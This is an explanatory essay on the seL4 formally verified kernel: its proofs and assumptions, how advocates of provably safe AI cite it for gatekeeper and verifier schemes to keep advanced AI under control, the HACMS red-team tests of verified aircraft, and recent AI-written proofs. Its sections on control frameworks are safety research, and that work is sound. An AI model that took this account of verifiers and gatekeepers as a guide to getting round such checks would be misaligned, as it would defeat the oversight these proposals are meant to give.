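# The seL4 verified kernel as evidence in arguments for provably safe AI

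## What was proved about seL4 and what was assumed

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. A team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, and the University of New South Wales designed it alongside a mathematical proof that its C code always behaves as a precise specification requires. A computer checked every step of that proof. Engineers call this kind of work formal verification. Earlier projects had verified highly simplified kernels or had finished only part of their proofs, and Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented theirs as the first for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

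Researchers who want advanced AI systems to come with mathematical safety guarantees have since often cited the kernel as a sign that such guarantees are possible for real software. Sceptics reply that we can learn little about AI from a kernel of under 10,000 lines. The strength of this evidence depends on what the team proved and what it assumed.

### Why a kernel fault matters

Ordinary programs run in a restricted processor mode, where the hardware stops them from accessing each other's memory. The kernel runs in a privileged mode and sets up those restrictions, so nothing protects the machine from the kernel's own mistakes. A single kernel bug can corrupt or leak any program's data, or stop the whole system. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that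 these systems contain thousands of faults.

A microkernel limits the privileged part of an operating system to a few basic services, such as passing messages between programs and controlling access to memory. Device drivers, file systems and networking run outside it as ordinary programs. In 2009 seL4 consisted of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, a low-level language that a kernel needs for operations C cannot express.

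Microkernels had a reputation for being slow because programs have to send messages through the kernel instead of calling each other directly. Klein and colleagues measured a one-way message in seL4 at 224 processor cycles. OKL4, a comparable kernel, took 206 cycles on the same board with a hand-tuned assembly routine and 756 without it. In 2009, though, the proof did not yet cover seL4's optimised message path, so the 224-cycle figure came from a slightly different version of the kernel than the one that was verified.

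### Proof over all inputs

In a shorter version of *seL4*, Klein, Andronick, Elphinstone and colleagues (2010) explain the difference between proof and testing with one line of C, which sets z to x/y if x < y and to y/x otherwise. Two tests, x = 4 with y = 2 and x = 8 with y = 16, pass and together execute every line and take both branches. But the code divides by zero when x = −1 and y = 0, or when x = 0 and y = −1.

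A tester would find those cases in a single line of code but couldn't be sure of finding all of them in thousands of lines. A proof treats x and y as unknowns. Before the first division, the prover must show that x < y implies y ≠ 0. This is false, so the proof fails there and exposes the bug.

Early use of the seL4 kernel exposed 16 defects in its C code before the main verification work began, and verification found another 144. Most came from ordinary mistakes, such as typing errors or a misread specification. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but one place in the code tested for zero instead. Many of these defects could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

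### Three descriptions of one kernel

The team wrote its proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks each step mechanically. The proofs relate three descriptions of the kernel.

The *abstract specification* describes what each kernel operation does but not how. It specifies everything a program can observe, down to the binary format of arguments, but represents the kernel's data as sets, lists, trees and functions. Where several outcomes are acceptable, it permits all of them.

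The *executable specification* describes how the kernel works. A tool produced it by translating a Haskell prototype into Isabelle/HOL. The kernel's developers could run the prototype on a simulated machine with real user programs. The specification's data structures are close to those of the final code, and nearly all design choices are settled.

The team rewrote the Haskell prototype by hand in C because Haskell programs need a runtime system much larger than seL4 itself, and because hand-written C could be tuned for speed. The proof covers the finished C code, so it rules out mistakes in the rewriting. It does depend on the mathematical model of C being correct. The team therefore built that model from the bottom up, starting with memory as a function from addresses to bytes. They also avoided some features of C, including "goto" statements and calls through function pointers.

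The team also designed the kernel to make the proof easier. Concurrent code is much harder to reason about than sequential code, so they verified seL4 for a single processor only, kept interrupts disabled during nearly all kernel work, and had the kernel check for them at a few chosen points.

Klein and colleagues proved two theorems about seL4: the executable specification refines the abstract specification, and the C code refines the executable specification. One description of the kernel refines another when the more abstract one permits everything the more detailed one can do. Refinement is transitive, so the C code does only what the abstract specification allows. This property is called functional correctness, and it lets anyone who wants to know how the kernel behaves study the abstract specification instead of the code.

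### Forward simulation

A kernel can run for ever, so nobody can compare whole histories of two machines one by one. Forward simulation reduces the problem to single steps. It needs a relation R that pairs an abstract state σ with a concrete state s when both describe the same situation. The team then had to show, for every kind of step:

*If R(σ, s) holds and the concrete machine can move from s to s′, then the abstract machine can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.*

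If the two machines start in matching states, they match after one step, hence after two, and so on without limit.

The scheduler, for example, decides which program thread runs next. Suppose threads A, B and C are ready to run, and A has the highest priority.

1. The abstract scheduler picks any runnable thread, or else the idle thread, which does nothing. It permits four outcomes: A, B, C and idle.
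2. The executable specification searches a set of queues, one for each priority, from the highest down. It drops any thread that turns out not to be runnable and switches to the first one that is. The only outcome is A.
3. To match that step, the proof selects the abstract outcome in which the scheduler picked A. It must show that this outcome was available, in other words that the search can only ever return a runnable thread.
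4. In C the queues are linked lists in memory, which the code reaches through an array of pointers. Here R requires that following the pointers yields the same threads, in the same order, as the queue one level up. The proof must show that every function that touches the lists preserves the match. One such function changes a thread's priority: it unhooks the thread from one list and hooks it into another.

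The example also shows how little a specification can require. A scheduler that always chose the idle thread would satisfy this part of the abstract specification. The rule that high-priority threads run first appears only in the executable specification, and the theorem linking the C code to that middle layer guarantees that the code follows the rule.

### Invariants

The search in step 3 works only if the queues contain real threads, not stray bytes. This condition is an invariant, a statement about the kernel's state that holds before and after every operation. The team proved more than 150 invariants.

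A doubly linked list is a simple example. Each element points forward to the next and back to the previous one, and the invariant requires that if x points forward to y, then y points back to x. Inserting a new element between x and y takes several separate writes to memory, and the invariant is false partway through them. The proof has to show that the insertion restores the invariant and that no code relying on the list runs in the meantime. It also has to cover code unrelated to the list, since a stray write through any pointer in the kernel could damage the list. In the step from the abstract to the executable specification, invariants took 80% of the effort.

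Some invariants are specific to seL4 and justify its shortcuts. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to the block's previous contents. Searching the whole system for references would be slow. seL4 tracks access through capabilities, which are tokens that identify an object and confer rights over it, and arranges them in a tree that records which capability derives from which. Invariants guarantee that any object still in use has a capability in the right place in this tree. So if the capability for a block of memory has no descendants, the block is free, and the kernel can check this by comparing a couple of pointers.

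### What the theorem rules out

If the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes. It never follows a null pointer, writes past the end of an array or divides by zero. Every call to it returns to the calling program, so it cannot enter an infinite loop. It checks all arguments, and an attacker cannot subvert it with malformed ones.

The proof does not assume that the programs running on the kernel behave well. It models a user program as able to change any memory it has access to in any way, and to call the kernel at any time with any arguments, so the model includes buggy and malicious programs.

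These guarantees cover only the kernel. Drivers and applications can still fail, although a correctly configured supervisor program can stay in control. Klein and colleagues (2010) did not claim that seL4 is secure for all purposes. Security must be defined separately for each application, and the 2009 model was too coarse to settle some questions, such as whether information can leak through covert channels.

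### What the team assumed in 2009

Klein and colleagues listed what they had taken on trust:

- **The compiler.** They assumed that GCC, the program that turns C into machine instructions, did so correctly and in line with their model of C.
- **The assembly code.** This includes the routines that save and restore a program's state when the processor switches between programs.
- **The hardware.** The processor had to behave as its documentation describes.
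- **Cache management.** Processors keep fast copies of recently used memory and of address translations, and the kernel must flush them at the right moments. The team relied on ordinary testing here.
- **The boot code.** About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into its first consistent state. Forward simulation needs a matching pair of states to start from, and this code has to produce it.

The proof covered 7,500 lines of C, which was all of the kernel's C code except the boot code. The team also proved conditions that should make the kernel's own use of virtual memory safe, but argued only informally that the list of conditions was complete.

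Klein and colleagues also answer an imagined cynic's objection that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They agree, since the proof cannot guarantee that the specification describes what users want. But they reply that people can reason about the specification far more easily than the C code, because it is a third the size when both are written in the same notation, uses simpler concepts and cannot contain whole classes of bugs.

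The project's record gives the reply some support. Proving the first refinement required some 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one, and about half of these changes corrected errors in the algorithms or the design. But a refinement proof exposes a mistake in the specification only if the mistake conflicts with something else, such as an invariant or the layer below. If the whole team intended the same wrong behavior at every level, the proof would still succeed.

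### Closing some of the gaps

One way to gain confidence in a specification is to prove theorems about it that people can more easily recognise as what they want. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) brings together several such results. One shows that the kernel enforces access control: a program cannot change data without authorisation (integrity), and authority cannot spread beyond the limits the system's designer set. Another, on information flow, shows that a suitable configuration of seL4 prevents information from passing between separate parts of a system through the channels in the model. Both results combine with the proof of functional correctness, so they also hold for the C code.

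The team also extended the proof to the compiled machine code. An automatic tool proved that the machine code agrees with the C code, so the team no longer had to assume that the compiler and the linker, the program that assembles the final binary, were correct. The tool relies on automated solvers outside Isabelle/HOL for part of the work, so the result is not strictly one theorem in a single system. The team also verified the fast message path, which resolved the discrepancy over speed. They still had to assume that the hand-written assembly, boot code, cache management and hardware worked correctly.

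Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original verification, announced two more proofs in 2026. The first, announced on 29 June, covers functional correctness for the mixed-criticality systems (MCS) configuration on RISC-V processors. In such systems, safety-critical tasks share a processor with less important ones. The configuration lets a designer cap each task's processor time, for instance at 2 microseconds in every 10, and it changes large parts of the kernel. The second, announced on 21 August, covers confidentiality on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, which means that programs on seL4 cannot learn information without authorisation. The proofs of functional correctness and integrity on AArch64 were already complete.

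### What remains unproved

"seL4 is verified" is therefore shorthand for proofs that cover particular configurations on particular processors. The table combines the 2026 milestones with the list in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and the account of machine-code proofs in Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. The Foundation looks after the kernel, and Trustworthy Systems is the research group that created it.

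| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 32-bit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Arm 32-bit, hypervisor mode | yes | no | no | no |
| Arm 64-bit (AArch64) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RISC-V 64-bit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| RISC-V 64-bit, MCS | yes | no | no | no |
| Intel/AMD 64-bit | yes | no | no | no |

No multicore configuration of seL4 has a complete proof. A design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core is in development, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules its verification to finish in the third quarter of 2028. The MCS proof for AArch64 is also in progress.

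The proofs rest on fewer assumptions than they did in 2009. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly on Arm, cache management and the boot code. It also lists hardware that works as the model predicts, which excludes physical tampering. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are assumed to be absent or well behaved, because a misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proofs leave out timing channels, through which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take. In September 2026, Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection?* was still describing the next steps towards verifying defences against them.

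The proof also depends on the proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL. The team argued in 2010 that an error in its small checking component was extremely unlikely to affect their proof, and that in case of doubt someone could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines. The second point has held up less well. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, discusses a supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a problem in number theory. Lean, another proof assistant, accepted it because of a bug in its core, and an independent checker accepted it too. Paulson, who created Isabelle, notes that people have found bugs of this kind in Isabelle as well, and he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught one that the main system had missed.

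Experience suggests that the older assumptions are the greater worry. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. But developers have found defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. In July 2026, the foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* disclosed a serious one. On 32-bit Arm, a program with sufficient privileges could crash the system by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer mapped. The kernel did not check whether the memory was mapped, so the processor raised a fault. The bug was present in all earlier versions, including the verified ones. The theorem that the kernel never crashes was still true, because it assumed that cache operations work correctly, but it did not rule out this crash.

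The developers then audited the code that the proofs do not cover in verified configurations. This led to release 17.0.0, which was out by the end of October. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the AI company Anthropic reported a number of the issues fixed in the release.

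## How advocates of provably safe AI use seL4

The advocates' argument from seL4 has three premises:

1. Engineers have proved a useful, real system correct.
2. The main obstacle to proving much more was human labour, and AI can supply that labour.
3. What people did for a kernel they can also do for AI systems, or at least for the computers and machines around them.

This argument is a reconstruction, as no advocate sets it out in these steps, and not all advocates rely on seL4. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) asserts all three premises. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for the second and third without citing the kernel. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, took a similar position when it launched a research programme in 2024. It rewrote the programme's thesis in 2026, and the new version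 does cite seL4.

### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro write that people have, with "gargantuan effort", created entire operating systems with proofs of their properties, and they give seL4 as the example. They overstate the achievement a little, since seL4 is a kernel, not a full operating system. They conclude that AI must build operating systems with such proofs rapidly and at scale if provably safe infrastructure is to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) under control.

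Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to produce proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification, and the machine checks the proof before it runs the program. (With seL4, the kernel's developers check the proof on their own computers, and the device running the kernel doesn't check it.) They divide the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They think machine learning already beats people at discovering algorithms in many areas, and they want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping. They expect AI to take over writing the code and the proof, which are the hard tasks.

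Advocates are optimistic because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but a checker for the MetaMath proof system takes only 300 lines of Python. These advocates would therefore let an untrusted AI write both the code and the proof, but not the checker. Splitting a proof into parts also shrinks the search. If each step offers two choices, a 20-step proof has about a million candidates, while two separate 10-step proofs have about 2,000 between them.

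Provably compliant hardware would make the checks compulsory. A graphics processor of this kind would run only programs that came with a valid proof, and a DNA synthesiser would make only sequences that came with a proof of safety. If sensors detected tampering, the device's cryptographic keys would be erased. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the processors that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

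They do not expect anyone to verify a large neural network as the seL4 team verified a kernel, because the network's inner workings look "far too messy". They expect most of the powerful systems in their scheme to be ordinary software. They think neural networks are better at learning than other kinds of program but have no special advantage after training, so an AI could learn a skill as a network and then have it rewritten as code. Either the AI would write the code itself, or a second AI would extract the algorithm by examining the trained network. They concede that the first route may need an AI already at the level of AGI, which some researchers think would be too late. Their argument from kernels to AI therefore depends on converting a powerful model into code, which nobody had done when they wrote.

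### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Tegmark and Omohundro are also among the 17 authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which places their proposal in a wider family. A guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
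- **A verifier** shows that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, and gives evidence that others can audit.

The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should include too many possibilities rather than too few. The specification should reflect levels of risk that society has chosen. For example, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a limit of one in 10,000 on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

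Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Test templates filled in at random for wider coverage |
| 4 | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
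| 5 | Automated attacks that also use its internal states |
| 6 | A method that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | Level 7, with a known bound on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

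Strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this is very expensive even for simple properties of ordinary software, because it takes highly specialised labour. They propose training an AI to do most of this work. One model would translate mathematics and computer science from ordinary language into formal statements, and another would try to prove them. Successful proofs would become training data for both. They think such an AI could stay fairly safe, since it would interact only with a theorem prover and learn little about the rest of the world.

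This is the second premise, but the paper does not use seL4 as evidence for it. Neither the May nor the July 2024 version cites the 2009 seL4 paper.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" does not apply its scales to seL4, so the levels given here are an interpretation. The verifier, Isabelle/HOL, fits level 9 because it establishes that the probability of a violation is zero, relative to the model. It does not reach level 10 because the proof is far too long for a person to read. The specification consists of the kernel's abstract specification and the later security properties. It fits level 3 out of 7, which covers hand-written specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally.

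The world model is harder to place because its parts resemble different levels. seL4's proof allows user programs to do anything within their access rights, which resembles level 5, the top level, where a guarantee holds in all possible worlds. The processor model is an expert's description, not derived from physics, so it is closer to level 3. This part of the model is why the proof did not rule out the cache bug that developers disclosed in July 2026.

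Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much an imperfect world model weakens a safety guarantee. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and a proof shows that the AI is safe for *n* steps in the model. The AI is then safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 99% after 100 steps but only 37% after 10,000. A system that runs for a long time therefore needs an extremely accurate model, however good its verifier is. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that good models should be possible despite the world's complexity, because an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must itself have a good model of the world.

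### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

ARIA's programme, also called Safeguarded AI, set out to build this kind of system with a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA. Dalrymple, its first director, wrote a thesis for it in 2024 that centres on a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI operate only within agreed safety limits.

In Dalrymple's plan, AI models help experts write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and people review every change to it. Training then makes a controller for the grid easier to verify. Another AI searches for a proof that, from every plausible starting condition, the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a set limit. A small, formally verified checker must accept the proof before anyone deploys the controller.

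The plan also allows for checks while the system is running. Before each action, a verifier tries to confirm that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier cannot do so in time, the backup takes over. Besides grids, the candidates for a first demonstration included supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks.

Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade the world to use advanced AI only inside such systems. An appendix uses a simple game to show why agreement mattered. Two players each choose between safe design and mainstream AI. Payoffs run from 0 for an accident to 1 for winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well. Each player does best by matching the other's choice. If both choose safe design, each expects 0.66, and a player who switches to mainstream AI expects 0.51. If both choose mainstream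 AI, each expects 0.28, and a player who switches to safe design expects 0.08. These figures depend on guesses, including a 50% chance of an accident with mainstream AI and 0.6% with safe design.

The 2024 thesis does not mention seL4 or any test of it, either in the text or in its 58 references. At that point, Dalrymple based the case on what AI might soon do and did not appeal to what engineers had already verified.

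By May 2026 the programme had a new director, and Ammann (2026) explains two changes of plan in version 2.0 of *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to building tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

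seL4 enters at this point. Ammann writes that HACMS, a research programme at the US defence agency DARPA, showed that the approach was possible in principle. Verified components such as seL4, she says, "held up under sustained red-teaming on real systems, including a manned helicopter". Her next sentence adds that proof effort has scaled poorly with the size of systems, and that AI tools stand to change this. The 2009 seL4 paper also appears in the list of further reading, and operating-system kernels appear in a list of possible applications.

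Ammann states the first two premises almost side by side. Her version of the third is more cautious than the one in the 2024 thesis. Neural controllers for grids and vehicles remain a long-term aim, but the first target is much closer to seL4, namely conventional software that people or AI systems write and that AI-assisted attackers may try to break.

### The HACMS experiment

The HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) programme ran from 2012 to 2017 and aimed to find out whether formal methods could protect real vehicles from hackers. Its managers, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), say in *The HACMS program* that two existing achievements, seL4 and the verified C compiler CompCert, were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund it.

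One group of researchers rebuilt the software of two aircraft, a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself but carried a safety pilot during tests. A red team of professional attackers had six weeks to examine the original vehicles, with all the documentation and source code. They took over the quadcopter in flight. They made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew it themselves. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the attackers compromised the helicopter within an hour. They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to the seL4 team's *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

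The first rebuilt quadcopter did not use seL4, so its resistance to attack is evidence for formal methods in general but not for the kernel. It ran about 80,000 lines of new code, much of it in Ivory, a language that rules out common memory errors, on a small operating system called eChronos. The researchers proved that the software would discard any message that was malformed or lacked authentication. After another six weeks with full access to the code, the Red Team could not break in by radio. The rules excluded physical attacks, and the researchers accepted that they could not prevent an enemy from jamming the radio link.

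seL4 came to the quadcopter in the second phase. Each aircraft now had a flight computer, which kept it in the air, and a mission computer, which handled communications and the camera. The mission computer ran seL4 with two separate partitions, one for the critical code and one for Linux and the camera software. This time Fisher and colleagues gave the attackers a head start. They received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if they had already hacked it. In six weeks they could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight of either vehicle. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying, and destroyed the camera application without affecting any function needed for flight.

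A helicopter flight in Arizona in February 2017 repeated the test with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter stayed on course and the pilot never touched the controls. Boeing's own engineers had done most of the rebuilding. In 2021 DARPA invited everyone at the DEF CON hacking convention to attack the quadcopter, and Air Force Magazine reported that none succeeded.

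Most of the software on these aircraft had no proof of full correctness:

| Part | Software | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer, kernel | seL4 | Proofs of correctness and isolation |
| Communications, encryption and mission management | Ivory code | Memory safety, but no proof of full correctness |
| Helicopter's network component | C code | Careful programming, no proof |
| Camera software | Linux | None; designers assumed it was compromised |
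| Quadcopter's flight computer | eChronos | Formally verified |
| Helicopter's flight computer | VxWorks, a commercial system | No proof of the operating system |

The tool that assembled the final system was also mostly unverified, and the argument that the whole aircraft was secure remained informal. The design worked because the kernel separated the parts, so a failure in the camera software could not spread. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* states that this method suits properties that separation alone can enforce, and that it helps less when safety depends on the behaviour of many trusted components or of very large ones.

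The Red Team's account is less positive than Ammann's summary. In Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the team's leaders credit the builders with an "unprecedented level of security" against many important classes of attack, but report that vulnerabilities remained at the end. Some were in communications, much of which the programme had placed out of scope. Others arose because non-expert users misunderstood what the tools guaranteed.

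The remaining group came from specifications that did not match what people wanted. One aircraft violated its geofence, the boundary it was supposed to stay inside. The attackers also found a way to make a ground vehicle in the same programme crash into obstacles, because its designers had modelled its braking poorly. These findings are compatible with seL4's success, since Cofer and colleagues quote the Red Team as finding no breach of isolation in the final verified components. But a proof that the kernel is correct could not have revealed the braking error, which was a mistake about the physical world.

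## Whether AI removes the cost of proof

The advocates' second premise is that human labour was the main obstacle to proving more software correct, and that AI can now supply that labour. The seL4 project is a useful first case for assessing this premise because Klein and colleagues reported in detail how they spent their time.

### What the seL4 proof cost

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20.

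| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools, libraries and language models of C and Haskell | 9 |
| Proof linking the executable specification to the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof linking the C code to the executable specification | under 3 |

The last two rows make up the 11 person-years of proof specific to seL4. By comparison, the abstract specification took about four months to write.

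Part of the effort came from doing this for the first time. The team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years, or 8 including development of the kernel itself. A standard cost model gave an estimate of 4 person-years for an ordinary kernel of seL4's size with no proof. The team also cited an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a high level of security certification, which comes to $87 million for seL4. So in 2009 proof already looked cheap compared with certification, but it was still expensive compared with ordinary programming.

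For that money the team got a kernel with far fewer bugs. None of the 144 defects they found while verifying the C code was a flaw in an algorithm, because they had already fixed those during the earlier, more expensive proof. The earlier flaws included missing checks on user input and operations that broke an invariant halfway through.

### From one kernel to a million lines

The complete proof, with its libraries and automatically generated parts, ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle. That is about 23 lines of proof for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. At the rate of 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, a million lines of code would need

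11 × 1,000,000 / 8,700 ≈ 1,260 person-years.

The figure falls to about 690 under the team's estimate for a repeat. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines, so verifying one would take too much work at either rate.

Both figures assume that effort grows in proportion to code, which is only a rough guide. Every operation in the kernel has to preserve every invariant, so a kernel with 100 operations and 150 invariants would have 15,000 pairs to check. If that kernel doubled in size and both numbers doubled with it, there would be 60,000 pairs. If effort grew in proportion to the number of pairs, a million lines would take about 145,000 person-years.

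Real projects should do much better than that, because most pairs are trivial. An operation that never touches a list can't break it, but the prover still has to show that it never touches the list. Klein and colleagues found that the difficulty of this depends on how cleanly the code separates its data. Kernels tend to separate their data poorly. The proof effort for an application built from separate modules might grow much closer to linearly.

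The effort needed to change seL4 shows the same effect on a small scale. The developers added a system call that ran a fixed sequence of existing calls, which took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. They also added reply capabilities, which are single-use tokens that the kernel creates on the fly to let a program answer a message. This changed less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

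Reply capabilities were hard to verify because creating or deleting any capability safely depends on many conditions, and the kernel had previously done so only in carefully controlled places. The team had to prove those conditions on many new paths through the code. Some turned out to be false, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces had enlarged the Haskell code by 37%, yet re-verification took only one and a half to two times as long as for reply capabilities.

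### Language models on seL4's own proofs

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI-written proofs would transform the economics of formal verification. Language models often make things up, but this hardly matters when they write proofs, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. Tegmark and Omohundro had also relied on proofs being easier to check than to find when they called for AI to build verified systems.

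Early tests on seL4 gave this only modest support. In a test before 2025, GPT-4 proved an average of 27% of 340 selected seL4 theorems. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then trained a small model on about 200,000 explained steps from the existing seL4 proofs, excluding the proofs reserved for testing. It proved 52% of 660 theorems. The two tests used different theorems, so the rates are not strictly comparable. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives the example of a seL4 theorem that people had proved in three steps. The language models tried on it failed to prove it, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof assistant.

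Results from a 7-billion-parameter model show little about what the best models can do. More importantly, these tests leave out much of the work. People had already stated the theorems, and Zhang and colleagues also gave their model the definitions and earlier lemmas that each proof needed. In 2009, most of the effort in the larger proof went into finding and establishing invariants. Proofcraft described its June 2026 proof of seL4's mixed-criticality configuration as "years in the making" and did not mention AI in its announcement.

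### Proofs for libraries and for Signal

The strongest evidence for the premise comes from software other than seL4. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published proofs about libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source code by fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watches for crashes. A short program called a fuzz target passes each input to the library. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes turning such tests into theorems. Claude, the company's AI model, had to prove that nothing goes wrong for any possible input, whereas a fuzzer tries only some of them.

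Claude did this for 123 libraries, and the proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs guarantee the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). The proofs average about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 entry points. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years in code that Google's fuzzers test continuously.

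The guarantee holds only for those entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, and for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. It is also much weaker than functional correctness, because a library that unpacked a file incorrectly without crashing would still satisfy the theorem. The method could cover 123 libraries in large part because "does not crash" is the same requirement for each one, whereas the seL4 team wrote a 4,900-line abstract specification for a single kernel. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on specifying the environment in which a program runs, acknowledges that Anthropic and Theorem have made the proofs public.

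Google DeepMind chose a narrower target and a richer property to prove. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) that agents called AlphaProof Code had verified the core cryptographic protections of Signal, the messaging app, down to machine instructions. They wrote that the proof is over three million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the accompanying paper gives about 6.5 million. The work took four weeks.

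The theorems concern a small program that uses Signal's own library to set up a session between two people and exchange messages. They cover the secrecy and authenticity of messages. They also show that if keys are stolen, earlier messages stay secret and the conversation can become private again. These results apply to attackers with ordinary computers and rest on stated assumptions about the underlying cryptography. A separate proof, in a more idealised model, covers the secrecy of the opening handshake against a future quantum computer. The project did not verify key generation or the rest of the library.

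People still had a lot to check. The proof assumes that about 26,000 lines defining security and modeling the processor are correct, and the agents flagged roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review. To see whether the theorems could catch real mistakes, the team put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and the agents proved that each bug violated a security theorem.

Neither project tried to prove, as the seL4 team did, that a whole program does exactly what a complete specification requires. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*. For parts of a widely used compression library, they proved memory safety and partial functional correctness, meaning that if the code finishes, its result matches a mathematical model. AI agents wrote the proofs and carried revisions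 through them, while people controlled the models and specifications. One decoding function took 1,595 agent sessions.

### A whole kernel in 102 days

The closest match to seL4 is xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). Zeldovich also worked on the OSS-Fuzz proofs. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines in Rocq, another proof assistant. The project took 102 days, including building the proof framework. It exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and one in the official mathematical model of RISC-V processors.

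Their main theorem describes what a user can see on the screen. If someone types "echo hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This must hold with several processor cores running, and the kernel must recover correctly if the power fails at any moment. The proof covers the boot code and assembly routines, and it starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody needs to trust the compiler.

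seL4's proofs still leave out multicore operation, boot code and assembly. Klein and colleagues had called the gaps in their 2009 proof a matter of available resources and not a fundamental limit. The xv6 result bears them out, and this is probably the best single piece of evidence that labour was the obstacle.

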